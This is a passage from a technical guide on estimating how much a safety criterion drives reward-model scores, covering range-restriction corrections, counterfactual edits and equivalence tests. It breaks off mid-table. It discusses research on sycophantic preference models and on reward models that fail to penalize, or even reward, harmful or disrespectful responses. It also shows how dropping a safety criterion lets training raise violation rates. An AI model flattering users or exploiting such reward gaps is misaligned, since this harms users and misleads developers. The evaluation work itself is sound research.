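| −5.0 | −7.0 to −3.0 | 1 | 0.0000006 | A large penalty, if this one violation is typical |
| −1.0 | −3.0 to 1.0 | 1 | 0.32 | Too little data to tell |
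| −0.05 | −0.11 to 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.11 | At most a small penalty |

The last two results are both "not significant", but only the last is evidence that the reward model barely penalizes violations. To support that claim formally, the analyst would choose the largest penalty that is too small to matter and run an equivalence test against it.

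## Correcting a safety correlation for restricted range

An analyst whose data contain few violations may want to know how much safety would explain where violations are more common. Personnel psychologists have a similar problem. An employer tests applicants, hires the high scorers and later compares their scores with their job performance, but cannot observe how the rejected applicants would have performed. Scores vary less among the people hired than among all applicants, so the correlation between score and performance is lower among those hired, even if an extra point on the test predicts the same gain in performance in both groups.

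Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.50 with performance among applicants, and the employer hires the top-scoring half. If scores are normally distributed, their standard deviation among those hired is about 60% of the standard deviation among all applicants, and the correlation falls to 0.33. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) describes a demonstration with real aptitude scores. The correlation fell steadily as the selected group shrank from everyone to the top tenth, and at every step the corrected correlation was closer to the full-group value than the uncorrected one.

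### The Case 2 formula

Pearson published corrections for restricted range in 1903, and Thorndike sorted them into numbered cases in 1949. Le and Schmidt (2006) call Case 2 by far the most widely used:

corrected r = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the observed correlation and u is the criterion's standard deviation in the target population divided by its standard deviation in the data. *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, the R Documentation page for a function in the statistics package psych, gives the same formula. Many personnel papers define u as the inverse of this ratio, so anyone using a published value should check which definition it follows.

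The formula follows from two assumptions. Let b be the slope of the reward on the criterion, s the criterion's standard deviation in the data, and e the standard deviation of everything else in the reward. Then

r² / (1 − r²) = b²s² / e²

If b and e are the same in the target population, only s changes. It is multiplied by u, so the right-hand side is multiplied by u². Solving for the new correlation gives Case 2.

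In the worked function, V has a standard deviation of 0.0316 at a violation rate of 0.1% and 0.3 at a rate of 10%, so u is 9.49. The correlation between violations and the reward is −0.111 at the lower rate. The corrected value is

−0.111 × 9.49 / √(1 + 0.0123 × 89.1) = −0.728

Its square is 0.529, which matches the 52.9% share calculated earlier for a violation rate of 10%.

A simpler method is to apply the same coefficient at the new violation rate. Putting a penalty of 5 points and a violation rate of 10% into the earlier variance formula gives safety a share of 2.25/4.25, again 52.9%. This method relies on the same assumptions as Case 2 but makes them easier to see, because the analyst has to state that the penalty is still 5 points in the target population. It also extends to several correlated criteria if the analyst knows their variances and correlations in that population.

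The correction can also weaken a correlation. Developers sometimes build datasets in which half of the responses are violations. In such a dataset, safety would explain 76% of the variance in the worked function, with a correlation of −0.870. If violations occur in 0.1% of responses in the target population, u is 0.063 and Case 2 changes the correlation to −0.111. Carretta and Ree call the excess variation range enhancement. They cite a 2005 paper whose authors knew of no one who had applied the correction to correlations from extreme groups. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of the testing industry, criticizes researchers more generally for preferring corrections that raise their estimates to those that lower them.

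### When the slope or the residual spread changes

Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, give an exact condition for Case 2 to be right. Let

W = (slope in the data / slope in the target population) × (residual standard deviation in the target population / residual standard deviation in the data)

The Case 2 correction gives an exact estimate if W equals 1, one that is too low if W is below 1, and one that is too high if W is above 1. Two errors can cancel, but the analyst usually can't know whether they do.

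Gross and Fleischman tried the formula on six sets of test scores from 913 schoolchildren. None of the six had both a straight-line relationship and a constant residual spread. When selection depended at least partly on a second test, the errors were at most 14% when nine tenths of the children were selected, but reached 37% when seven tenths were. The corrected correlation was still usually more accurate than the uncorrected one. But in one dataset, the slope rose and the residual spread shrank at high scores, and the correction made nearly every estimate worse.

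These extrapolations were much milder than the one in the worked function. Hiring the top tenth of applicants on a normally distributed test gives a u of about 2.4, compared with 9.49 here. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) also warns that selection can magnify the effects of departures from linearity and constant variance.

Linearity is less of a concern with a yes-or-no violation variable, because a straight line can always pass through two group averages. The assumption of constant residual variance can still fail. Suppose the rest of the reward has a standard deviation of 1.41 among safe responses but 3 among violations, perhaps because the reward model penalizes some violations far more than others. At a violation rate of 0.1%, this hardly affects the overall residual variance. At 10%, the residual variance rises from 2 to 2.7, and the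 violation variable explains 45% of the reward variance instead of the 53% predicted under constant residual variance.

To check this assumption, the analyst can compare the spread of the residuals among violating and safe responses. With only ten violations the test is weak, because the 95% interval for the standard deviation of their residuals runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value, if the residuals are normally distributed. If harm is scored on a graded scale, the analyst should also check whether the average reward, adjusted for the other criteria, falls in even steps from one level of harm to the next.

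### No violations, or only mild ones

If the data contain no violations, V has a standard deviation of zero. The observed correlation is then 0/0, and computing u also requires dividing by zero.

With only a single violation, the formula can be computed, but the answer isn't reliable. *Measured or Real?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in correcting for measurement error, where the analyst divides by an estimate of reliability. Its procedure is to test first whether that estimate can be distinguished from zero, and to make the correction only if it can. An analyst correcting for restricted range could similarly set a minimum number of violations in advance.

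The violations in the data also have to resemble those in the target population. Suppose the reward model deducts 1 point for a mild violation and 9 for a severe one, and the dataset contains only mild ones. In the target population, 5% of responses are mild violations and 5% are severe. Applying the observed 1-point penalty to all 10% would attribute 4% of the variance to safety, when the actual penalties account for 66%. In Gross and Fleischman's terms, the slope is 1 in the data and averages 5 in the target population.

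The analyst could not detect the mistake from mild cases, however many they collected. The reward model could equally well ignore severe violations, which would make the correction too high. A corrected share should therefore apply only to the kinds of violation in the dataset.

### How uncertain is the corrected share?

The analyst can estimate the uncertainty in the corrected share by calculating it at the target violation rate with each end of the penalty's 95% interval. The table shows the results for typical samples from the worked function and a target rate of 10%.

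| Violations in the data | 95% range for the penalty | Safety's corrected share | Helpfulness's share over the same range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 10,000 | 4.4 to 5.6 | 46% to 59% | 27% to 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 29% to 69% | 35% to 16% |

Ten violations are enough to show that safety would rank first at the new rate, but one is too few because helpfulness would rank first at the low end of the range.

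Carretta and Ree include a wrongly computed confidence interval among the common mistakes. An analyst could easily make this mistake by putting the corrected correlation of −0.728 and the sample size of 10,000 into the textbook formula. The resulting interval for safety's share, 52% to 54%, is far too narrow because it treats the corrected correlation as if it came from 10,000 responses in the target population. The analyst should compute the interval for the coefficient first and then convert its endpoints. Both ranges in the table assume that the target violation rate is exactly 10%.

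### What determined which responses are in the data?

The right correction depends on why safety varies so little. In the simplest case, a developer selected responses on safety itself. Suppose 10% of the responses in a pool are violations, and a moderation filter removes a random 99% of the violations. About 0.1% of the remaining responses are then violations. The penalty per violation is the same as in the full pool, so Case 2 works. Real filters probably miss subtle violations more often than blatant ones, which would make the remaining violations unrepresentative in the way described above.

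A developer may instead select on a related variable. Take the earlier two-criterion example, in which safety has a correlation of 0.4 with the reward and 0.5 with helpfulness. If the developer keeps only the more helpful half of the responses, the standard deviation of safety falls by just 8%, but its correlation with the reward falls from 0.40 to 0.26. Case 2 takes account only of the 8% and raises the correlation to 0.28. Thorndike's Case 3 uses the variable that determined the selection, here helpfulness:

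corrected r = (r + r₁r₂(k² − 1)) / √[(1 + r₁²(k² − 1))(1 + r₂²(k² − 1))]

In this formula, r is the observed correlation between safety and the reward (0.26), r₁ is the correlation between safety and helpfulness (0.33), r₂ is the correlation between helpfulness and the reward (0.41), and k is the ratio of target to observed standard deviation for helpfulness (1.66). With these post-selection values, the formula gives a corrected correlation of 0.40. A regression that includes helpfulness also recovers the original coefficients. If the developer selected on several variables, Carretta and Ree recommend a multivariate correction, which requires the correlations among the predictors.

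Dataset documentation often doesn't say what the developer selected on. The Case IV correction was designed for selection on an unobserved variable, but it assumes that this variable is unrelated to the outcome once the analyst accounts for the predictor. *Revisiting Case IV* describes this assumption as untestable and difficult to meet. For a reward model, the assumption would fail if the developer had filtered on general quality, because quality affects the reward separately from safety.

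Selecting responses by the reward itself distorts the correlation most. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues used this method in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) to study whether the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 favoured answers that flatter the user. In one experiment, they sampled 32 responses to each prompt and had the preference model choose the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. In the worked function with a violation rate of 10%, a violation would almost never be the best of 32.

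Even with a milder filter, the few violations that pass can bias the estimated penalty. Suppose a developer keeps every response with a reward above zero. Half of the safe responses pass, but only about one violation in 5,000 does, and those violations pass because their helpfulness and noise are exceptionally high. In a regression on the surviving responses, the estimated penalty is about 1.9 points instead of 5, even with helpfulness included. Case 2 would apply this wrong penalty to the target population. If the developer saved the discarded responses, scoring them too removes the problem.

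### A dataset selected for helpfulness

Sharma and colleagues' best-known analysis is an example of selection by subset, because its 15,000 pairs all came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on about two dozen features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A Bayesian logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the human choices in held-out data, roughly as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

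Agreeing with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. The exact ranking changed when the researchers left out part of the data or one of the features, and in some of these checks authoritativeness ranked higher.

None of the features measured harm. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF was irrelevant to a study of flattery, so leaving it out was reasonable. But safety's absence from the ranking doesn't show how much annotators cared about it, and Case 2 can't be used to estimate this because there is no safety correlation to correct. Revel and colleagues, who labelled harmlessness across the whole dataset, found that it had the largest effect of any feature on a reward model trained on that data.

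The ranking also can't show how the Claude 2 preference model treated harm. That model learned helpfulness from human judgments but harmlessness from an AI system's judgments, and the 15,000 pairs did not include the AI system's judgments.

Adding a harm feature might not have been enough. The regression used a prior with a scale of 0.01, which pulled every coefficient towards zero. If safety had differed in 100 of the pairs, independently of the other features, and people had chosen the safer response every time, the median estimate would still have given it only a 50.2% chance of winning. This prior suited common features in a large dataset, but it would have hidden almost any effect of a rare one.

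### The dispute over excessive correction

Personnel researchers disagree about how often to correct for restricted range. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) started the current dispute by arguing, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, that their field, including their own earlier work, had corrected too much and therefore overestimated how well hiring tests predict job performance. Their revised estimates were mostly 0.10 to 0.20 lower.

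The correction requires the standard deviation of test scores among applicants, which many studies don't report. Researchers had often taken the ratio u from the few studies that reported it and applied it to all the others. In one European review, the ratios came from 20 of 120 studies and averaged 1.61. Applying that average to all the studies, together with a correction for errors in the performance ratings, raised the mean correlation from 0.29 to 0.62. Yet 78% of the studies had tested people who already had the job, and employers had probably hired most of them on some basis other than the test.

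When an employer selects applicants on something other than the test, the spread of test scores usually shrinks only a little. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if the test correlates at 0.5 or less with whatever the employer used, and the employer hires more than a tenth of applicants, the standard deviation of test scores stays at 90% or more of its original value. They recommended against correcting the correlation in such studies unless credible figures are available. They called this conservative estimation, because a small underestimate seemed better than a large overestimate.

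They also criticised the usual substitutes for missing figures, such as inferring u from the proportion of applicants accepted. Across 174 American colleges, the average offer rate of 62% would imply a u of 1.54 for SAT scores, but the actual average was 1.2, because colleges don't select on SAT scores alone. For the same reason, an analyst can't use the share of responses a filter rejected to infer how much it narrowed the range of safety.

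*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the advice against correcting studies of existing employees. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023), Sackett and colleagues said they support correction whenever the necessary figures are available. They accepted that restriction can be severe when an employer selects on something very similar to the test or hires very few of its applicants, but thought this uncommon.

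Part of the disagreement concerns an influential 1983 analysis by Hunter, who had no applicant data and instead pooled employees from many jobs. His figures imply a u of about 1.5. Sackett and colleagues put it at about 1.16, using a later reanalysis of the same body of studies and an adjustment for the pooling. Schoen, in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, was more sceptical than either side and called the use of corrected figures in hiring "a dubious practice".

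In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) objected to the ranking of tests based on the revised estimates. Only some of the correlations were corrected, so a difference between two tests could reflect their true merit, different amounts of restriction or different treatment by the researchers. They recommend treating all predictors alike and checking how much the results depend on the assumptions. In *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) replied that conservative estimation means something narrower than their critics assumed, and that most of the objections concern other choices. In *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) defend cognitive ability tests, which fell most in the revised ranking.

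For reward models, the objection to mixed rankings, which compare corrected criteria with uncorrected ones, seems the most important. Suppose an analyst corrects safety to a violation rate of 10% but leaves helpfulness uncorrected, without checking how much it varies in the target population. Safety then explains 53% of the variance and helpfulness 24%. If helpfulness varies twice as much in the target population as in the data, correcting both reverses the order, with safety explaining 31% and helpfulness 55%.

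Sackett and colleagues' demand for credible figures also applies here, but their default of making no correction is harder to justify. A low estimate in hiring might make an employer trust a test too little, whereas a low estimate for safety might persuade a developer that the criterion is dispensable, so underestimating is not the cautious error here. Without those figures, it is better to report the coefficient and say that the share in the target population is unknown.

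An analyst who can sample responses from the target population and label the criteria there doesn't need the correction, because they can run the regression on that sample. Personnel researchers don't have this option because they can't measure the job performance of applicants who were never hired, whereas a reward model can score any response.

### Choosing and declaring the target population

In the worked function, safety's share ranges from zero to 76%, depending on the violation rate. An analyst who chooses the rate after seeing the results can therefore make safety look as important or unimportant as they like. The analyst should choose the rate beforehand, based on the decision the analysis is meant to inform.

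If the reward model will train a chatbot, the relevant responses are those the chatbot produces on the training prompts. If it will choose among several drafts, the relevant responses are all the drafts, including the ones it rejects. For a question about deliberate misuse, they are responses to hostile prompts. Carretta and Ree make a similar point about tests for pilots, where the right comparison group is people who apply to be pilots, not a random sample of the public.

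If training reduces the violation rate from 4% to 0.1%, safety's share in the worked function falls from 32% to 1.2%. The analyst should report the share at both rates, or report it for one named stage of training.

A declaration needs enough detail for someone else to draw the same kind of sample. For example, an analyst might write, "The target population is two responses per training prompt from the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning. Reviewers found violations in 200 of 5,000 sampled responses, about three quarters of them mild." The declaration should also give the standard deviations of the other criteria in that sample and the correlations among all the criteria. The violation rate of 4% is an estimate, with a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 4.5% if the sampled responses are independent. Across that interval, safety's share in the worked function ranges from 29% to 35%,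 even if the penalty is known exactly.

Uncorrected correlations should be reported beside the corrected ones. Carretta and Ree quote this recommendation from a 1981 analysis of more than 700 validity studies. The stated reason was that reporting both would be less misleading than reporting only the uncorrected correlations. For a safety criterion, the table should also show the violation rate behind each figure.

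## Testing the reward model's response to violations directly

A reward model can score any text, so an analyst can write a compliant and a violating version of the same response, score both and take the difference. The average difference across such pairs estimates how much a violation changes the score, even if violations are rare in practice.

Suppose the prompt comes from someone who sleeps badly. One version of the response recommends a regular bedtime and less coffee. The other has the same length, tone and layout but recommends doubling the dose of a prescribed sleeping pill. If the rewards are 2.1 and −2.6, the penalty estimated from this pair is 4.7 points.

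The other qualities are hard to hold fixed because a refusal and a detailed harmful answer differ in helpfulness as well as safety. If the refusal is two standard deviations less helpful, their scores in the worked function differ by only 3 points, which understates the penalty. Using a safe version that still answers the harmless part of the request avoids much of this problem. The analyst can also score both versions for helpfulness and adjust for any remaining difference.

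Both versions should also contain the same alarming words where possible. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) warns that safety scores learned from pairs can mark harmless responses as unsafe, and its examples include responses with words such as "dangerous" and "lock picking".

The experiment also needs a control edit, which rewords the compliant response without adding a violation. *DynaCF* (2026) makes similar edits, changing formatting, length or tone but not content, and measures how far the reward gap moves. If harmless rewording typically lowers the reward by a point, a one-point drop after adding a violation is not evidence of a safety penalty.

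### How much precision an enriched sample adds

An enriched sample is designed to contain a higher proportion of violations than the target population. The table uses the earlier formula for the standard error of the safety coefficient, 1/√(n × p(1 − p)), except in the last row.

| Sample from the worked function | Violations | Standard error of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random responses, 0.1% violation rate | About 1 | 1.0 |
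| 10,000 random responses, 0.1% violation rate | About 10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 responses, half of them violations | 500 | 0.063 |
| 500 matched pairs, noise correlated at 0.8 | 500 | 0.028 |

A random sample would need about 250,000 responses to match the precision of the 1,000 in the third row. Matched pairs are even more precise because the two versions share a topic, a style and many other features included in the noise term, and the effects of those features cancel when the analyst subtracts one score from the other.

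The analyst can also collect natural violations instead of writing them. If 0.1% of responses are violations, finding 500 would take 500,000 responses. The earlier labeller, which catches every violation and wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, would flag about 5,500 of these for a manual check. With hostile prompts, about 40,000 responses would be enough at the 1.24% rate that Anthropic reported for requests that violate its policy. Either way, the analyst should select responses by their safety label, not by their reward.

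### Weighting the results back to the target population

The penalty measured in an enriched sample needs no correction if the reward model lowers the score by the same amount for every violation. Otherwise, the analyst has to weight each kind of violation by its share of the violations in the target population.

Take the earlier reward model that deducts 1 point for a mild violation and 9 for a severe one. An enriched sample with 250 violations of each kind gives an average penalty of 5 points. If nine in ten violations in the target population are mild, the average there is

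0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8

Unequal weights reduce precision. The effective number of violations is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is about 305, so the 500 weighted violations give about as much precision as 305 equally weighted ones.

Safety's share of the variance depends on the average squared penalty, which is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9. At a violation rate of 0.1%, that share is about 0.45%. Squaring the average penalty of 1.8 instead would give 0.16%.

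The same procedure works for prompts if the enriched sample has too many hostile ones. The weights have to come from a random, carefully labelled sample of the target population.

### Showing that a criterion does not matter

To support a claim that safety is irrelevant, the analyst needs an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then test whether the data rule out effects that large or larger.

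With a margin of 0.2 points, the analyst runs one test against a penalty of 0.2 or more and another against a bonus of 0.2 or more, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. If the true effect is zero, a power of 80% requires

standard error = 0.2 / (1.645 + 1.282) = 0.068

The value 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test, and 1.282 from allowing a 10% chance of missing on each side. The standard error formula then requires n × p(1 − p) to be about 214. A balanced sample needs about 860 responses to reach this, but a random sample with a violation rate of 0.1% needs about 214,000. If violations are hard to obtain, 250 violations and 1,500 safe responses give the same precision as 430 of each.

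These sample sizes are optimistic because they assume an effect of exactly zero. If the reward model deducts 0.1 points, a balanced sample needs about 2,470 responses to show that the penalty is below 0.2.

On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 0.2-point penalty means the safe response is preferred to an otherwise identical unsafe one 55% of the time. A penalty that small would not outweigh the gain from a violation that made an answer half a standard deviation more helpful, so treating it as negligible seems reasonable. A 0.2-point bonus for violations is more worrying, since training may amplify even a slight preference for them. The analyst might therefore set a tighter margin for bonuses than for penalties.

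### Rewriting twice to cancel errors

Language models can write hundreds of pairs much faster than a person can, but they tend to change more than the analyst wants. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) says it is intractable to edit text ideally, changing one attribute and nothing unrelated to it, and treats model-written versions as approximations. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed a way to cancel much of the error that the unwanted changes introduce.

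The method applies to any yes-or-no attribute. GPT-4o rewrites a response to switch the attribute, with an instruction to change nothing else, and then rewrites the result to switch it back. The method estimates the attribute's effect as the difference in reward between the two rewrites, without using the original response's score. If GPT-4o corrects spelling whenever it rewrites, both rewrites have correct spelling and the correction cancels out.

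One of their examples is a film review that begins with a vowel and has typos in 30% of its words. The reward model gave it −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite began with a consonant, had no typos, and scored −5.6. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typos, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites suggests that it has no effect, which is far more plausible.

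Reber and colleagues repeated this with more and more typos in the reviews that began with a vowel. The single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of average rewards both moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. The double-rewrite estimate also stayed close to zero when they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and measured the effect of length, which should barely change such a classifier's scores.

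For real reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, and smaller effects of sentiment. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs only about $60.

None of these attributes was safety, and the method may work less well for it. Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if GPT-4o makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, and if those changes affect the reward separately from the attribute. A language model may refuse to write the violating version, or write only a mild violation. It may also add a warning only when it makes a response safe. If the warning raises the reward by 0.5 points, a true penalty of 5 points is measured as 5.5.

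The method gives separate averages for responses that originally had the attribute and those that did not. At a violation rate of 0.1%, the overall average would come almost entirely from safe responses that GPT-4o had made unsafe, so the average for natural violations is usually more relevant.

### Edits that reverse a preference

Jiang and colleagues studied which edits reverse a reward model's choice between two responses. For each of 15 attributes, including harmlessness, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words and rewrites the text around them to make the preferred response worse on that attribute or the rejected response better. The preference flip rate is the share of pairs in which the edit reverses the choice.

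The study compared three small open reward models on 500 random pairs from each of three datasets, keeping the pairs on which all three models agreed. One dataset was the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which only one model had seen in training. That model often reversed its choice when GPT-4o made the preferred response more harmful, and harmlessness was among the attributes it was most sensitive to. This is some evidence that the method detects real safety penalties.

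A flip rate depends on both the penalty and the reward gap between the two original responses. If both responses in the worked function are safe, adding a violation to the preferred one reverses 99% of choices, while a penalty of 1 point would reverse 38%. In a dataset with gaps twice as large, these rates would fall to 79% and 20%. Reporting the change in reward alongside the flip rate is therefore better.

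GPT-4o's edits were also far from minimal. In the harmlessness dataset, the average word-level edit distance was 0.65, where 0 means identical text. The edits probably changed other qualities too, and there was no second rewrite to cancel those changes.

Testing each edit in both directions is a useful safeguard. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Attributes from Jiang and colleagues' contrastive explanations changed the reward as expected in both directions only 19% to 23% of the time. Attributes from a model that He and colleagues trained on the results of such tests did so 38% to 48% of the time. These figures cover explanations of all kinds, so they are not error rates for harmful edits.

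### Evidence of real insensitivity

Direct tests have found that some reward models fail to penalize violations or even reward them. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the preferred response avoids a question about betting on dog fights. The model trained on harmlessness data scored this response higher after GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user. It also scored the rejected response higher after GPT-4o added advice on identifying winning dogs, in one case higher than the preferred response. Two larger, 8-billion-parameter reward models also preferred some disrespectful versions. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common such failures are.

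A reward model can perform well in general and still fail in this way. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's safety accuracy can fall substantially while its chat accuracy hardly changes.

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, tested whether models can order cases by severity. They paired the same conversation with a strict and a lenient version of a safety rule. A model that applies the rules correctly should give a lower safety score under the strict version. They also used real pairs of responses from the Safe-RLHF dataset, in which people had picked the safer response. Guessing would be right half the time.

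| Model | Rule pairs, BeaverTails | Rule pairs, WildGuardMix | Response pairs, Safe-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 65% | 53% | 59% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61% | 60% | 64% |
| Their configurable reward model | 78% | 65% | 76% |

LlamaGuard, a classifier that labels responses as safe or unsafe, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) of 0.95 on WildGuardMix but was barely better than chance at ordering the rule pairs. This suggests that a model can recognise violations without being able to grade them.

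This is only indirect evidence about ordinary reward models, because the first three models in the table are classifiers or general assistants. Two of the columns also vary the rule and keep the response fixed. The new model had an advantage because its training data included pairs made in the same way. The pairs were also imperfect, since the intended order matched a manual check for 85 of 100 pairs of rules.

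Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models for a different weakness. They changed the wording or presentation of prompts and responses in ten ways, such as adding typos, substituting synonyms or translating the text. They then used the Bradley-Terry probability to measure how much the model's confidence in the correct response fell. The models were fairly stable on mathematics and code but much less so on chat and safety. Synonyms and translation caused some of the most widespread losses in the chat tests.

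Zang and colleagues did not intend their edits to add or remove violations, so the results do not measure a safety penalty, but they do suggest that a penalty measured in one style or language may not hold in another. The study's effect size is the average fall in confidence divided by its standard deviation across pairs, so a tiny but consistent fall, such as from 99% to 98% on every pair, would count as a very large effect.

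They reject a reward model only if the fall is both statistically significant and larger than a tolerable margin. The margin prevents a trivial effect from failing a model merely because the sample is large. This rule is not an equivalence test, because a model can also pass when the data are too noisy to show a fall. When they tested whether the results predict the quality of trained chatbots, they set the margin from the largest fall that was not significant. An analyst who wants to claim irrelevance should fix the margin before seeing any results.

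### What an average penalty can miss

#### Vetoes

A reward model may treat a violation as a veto that no amount of helpfulness can offset. For example, it might give safe responses a reward of H plus noise and violations a reward of −5 plus noise, regardless of their helpfulness. The average penalty is then 5 points, as in the worked function, but the penalty for an individual violation is 5 + H. A violation three standard deviations above average in helpfulness loses 8 points, and one three below loses 2.

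An interaction term can distinguish the two reward models:

reward = b₀ + b₁H + b₂V + b₃(H × V) + error

The coefficient b₃ is 0 in the worked function and −1 under the veto. In a balanced sample of 1,000 responses, its standard error is about 0.06, so the difference would be obvious. With one violation in a random sample of 1,000, the regression cannot estimate b₂ and b₃ separately.

Developers build rewards that behave in this way. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues multiply a safety score between 0 and 1 by a helpfulness score when they train a chatbot. If helpfulness runs from 1 to 5, lowering safety from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the reward by 4 points for the most helpful response and by 0.8 for the least helpful. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) multiplies a safety score by a format score of 0 or 1, so even a perfectly safe response gets a reward of 0 if its format is wrong.

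#### Severity thresholds

The reward may also fall in a step instead of gradually. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a reward of −1 for unsafe responses, 1.25 for safe ones and 2.5 for responses that are both safe and friendly. Two unsafe responses then get the same reward even if one is far more dangerous.

Suppose harm is rated from 1 to 5 and the reward drops only between levels 3 and 4, by 5 points. A straight line fitted to equal numbers of responses at each level has a slope of −1.5, although no single step lowers the reward by 1.5 points. If the dataset contains only levels 1 to 3, the slope is zero. An analyst can find such a threshold by writing versions of each response at every level of harm and comparing the average reward at each level.

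#### Weights that depend on the prompt

A reward model that deducts 10 points for violent instructions and nothing for privacy breaches has an average penalty of 5 points if the sample contains equal numbers of both. The average is even more misleading if the model penalizes some kinds of violation and rewards others, because the effects can cancel and let the average pass an equivalence test. The test should therefore cover each important category separately. Dividing 1,000 balanced responses among ten categories gives each category's estimate a standard error of 0.2, which is small enough to detect a large penalty but too large to show that the effect is within 0.2 points of zero.

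A reward model's response to other criteria can also depend on the subject. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (*Emergent Unfaithfulness*, 2026) scored faithful and unfaithful summaries with the reward model from Tulu 3, an open family of language models. The model scored the faithful summary higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics but only 78.6% on safety topics, such as health misinformation. Faithfulness may conflict with harmlessness on these topics, because a faithful summary of a false medical claim repeats the claim.

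Cao and colleagues fitted attribute weights to the verdicts of 21 language-model judges. They acknowledge that one set of weights per dataset cannot capture interactions between attributes or weights that vary by prompt. They also adapted judges to the preferred responses in each dataset, either by refitting the weights on 87 fixed attribute judgments or by training the judge. When they used all the training data, training the judge worked better for three of the four judges tested. For the smallest judge, training reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for refitting the weights.

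Either prompt-dependent weights or better judgments of the attributes themselves could explain that gap. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on which response was more harmful in 91.5% of cases, counting only cases where both gave a consistent answer. For factual accuracy, the figure was 64.2%. Judges who disagree overall may often see the same harm but weigh it differently. If a reward model outputs only a number, an analyst has to use edits to the response to infer what harm the model detected.

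### Do constructed violations resemble natural ones?

Constructed violations may be more blatant than natural ones, or may read as if a different author had written them. The penalty measured in the experiment could then poorly predict the reward model's behaviour in use.

Zahraei and colleagues found some evidence for this concern when they tested how language models summarise false or harmful claims. When summarising constructed documents on safety topics, some models reversed the source's claim without saying so in more than 40% of cases. With 328 real posts containing health misinformation, this happened in only 2 of 4,592 responses. The models were still unfaithful to the real posts in a large share of cases, but mostly by softening the claim. The constructed documents therefore revealed a real problem but gave a misleading picture of its usual form. The reward-model results also depended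 on how the test was constructed, since pairing the summaries a second way gave results that conflicted with those reported above.

To check for such a difference, the analyst can gather the available natural violations, write a compliant version of each, and compare the average penalty in these pairs with the average in the constructed pairs. With 50 natural and 500 constructed pairs from the worked function, and no noise shared within pairs, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.4 points either way. That is precise enough to confirm that a penalty near 5 points is not an artefact, but not to support a margin of 0.2.

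The analyst can also ask reviewers to guess which violations are natural and which are constructed. If reviewers do much better than chance, the features that gave the constructed ones away are the ones to fix. The analyst can then test whether the penalty is different for the constructed violations that reviewers most often mistook for natural ones.

Repairing a real violation reduces the problem, because only the compliant half of the pair is then artificial. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues went further by changing the rule and leaving the whole conversation as it was, but this works only for models that read a written policy. Ordinary reward models don't take a policy as input, so some constructed pairs are hard to avoid when violations are very rare. The results should then list natural and constructed pairs separately, with the number of each.

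## Deciding whether to drop or reweight a safety criterion

Scoring every response on every criterion costs money, so a developer may want to drop the criteria at the bottom of a ranking. In the worked function at a violation rate of 0.1%, dropping safety would look harmless. Without the noise, the full score is H − 5V and the shortened score is H. The correlation between them is

1 / √(1 + 25 × 0.001 × 0.999) = 0.988

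Dropping the criterion leaves the score unchanged for 999 responses in 1,000, but makes it 5 points too high for the one response the criterion was meant to catch.

### Training on the shortened score

The correlation describes the responses in the dataset, but training changes which responses the chatbot produces. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual training objective, which is to maximise the average reward of the chatbot, called the policy during training, minus λ times a measure of how far it has moved from its starting point. The best policy gives each response its original probability times exp(reward / λ), scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller λ lets the policy move further.

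Suppose violations are on average two standard deviations more helpful than safe responses, as they might be when prompts ask for something dangerous. The full and shortened scores still have a correlation of 0.988 in the original data. If every prompt has the same mix of responses, training multiplies the odds of a violation by

exp((2 − penalty) / λ)

The penalty is 5 in the full score and 0 in the shortened one.

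| λ | Violation rate after training on the full score | Violation rate after training on the shortened score |
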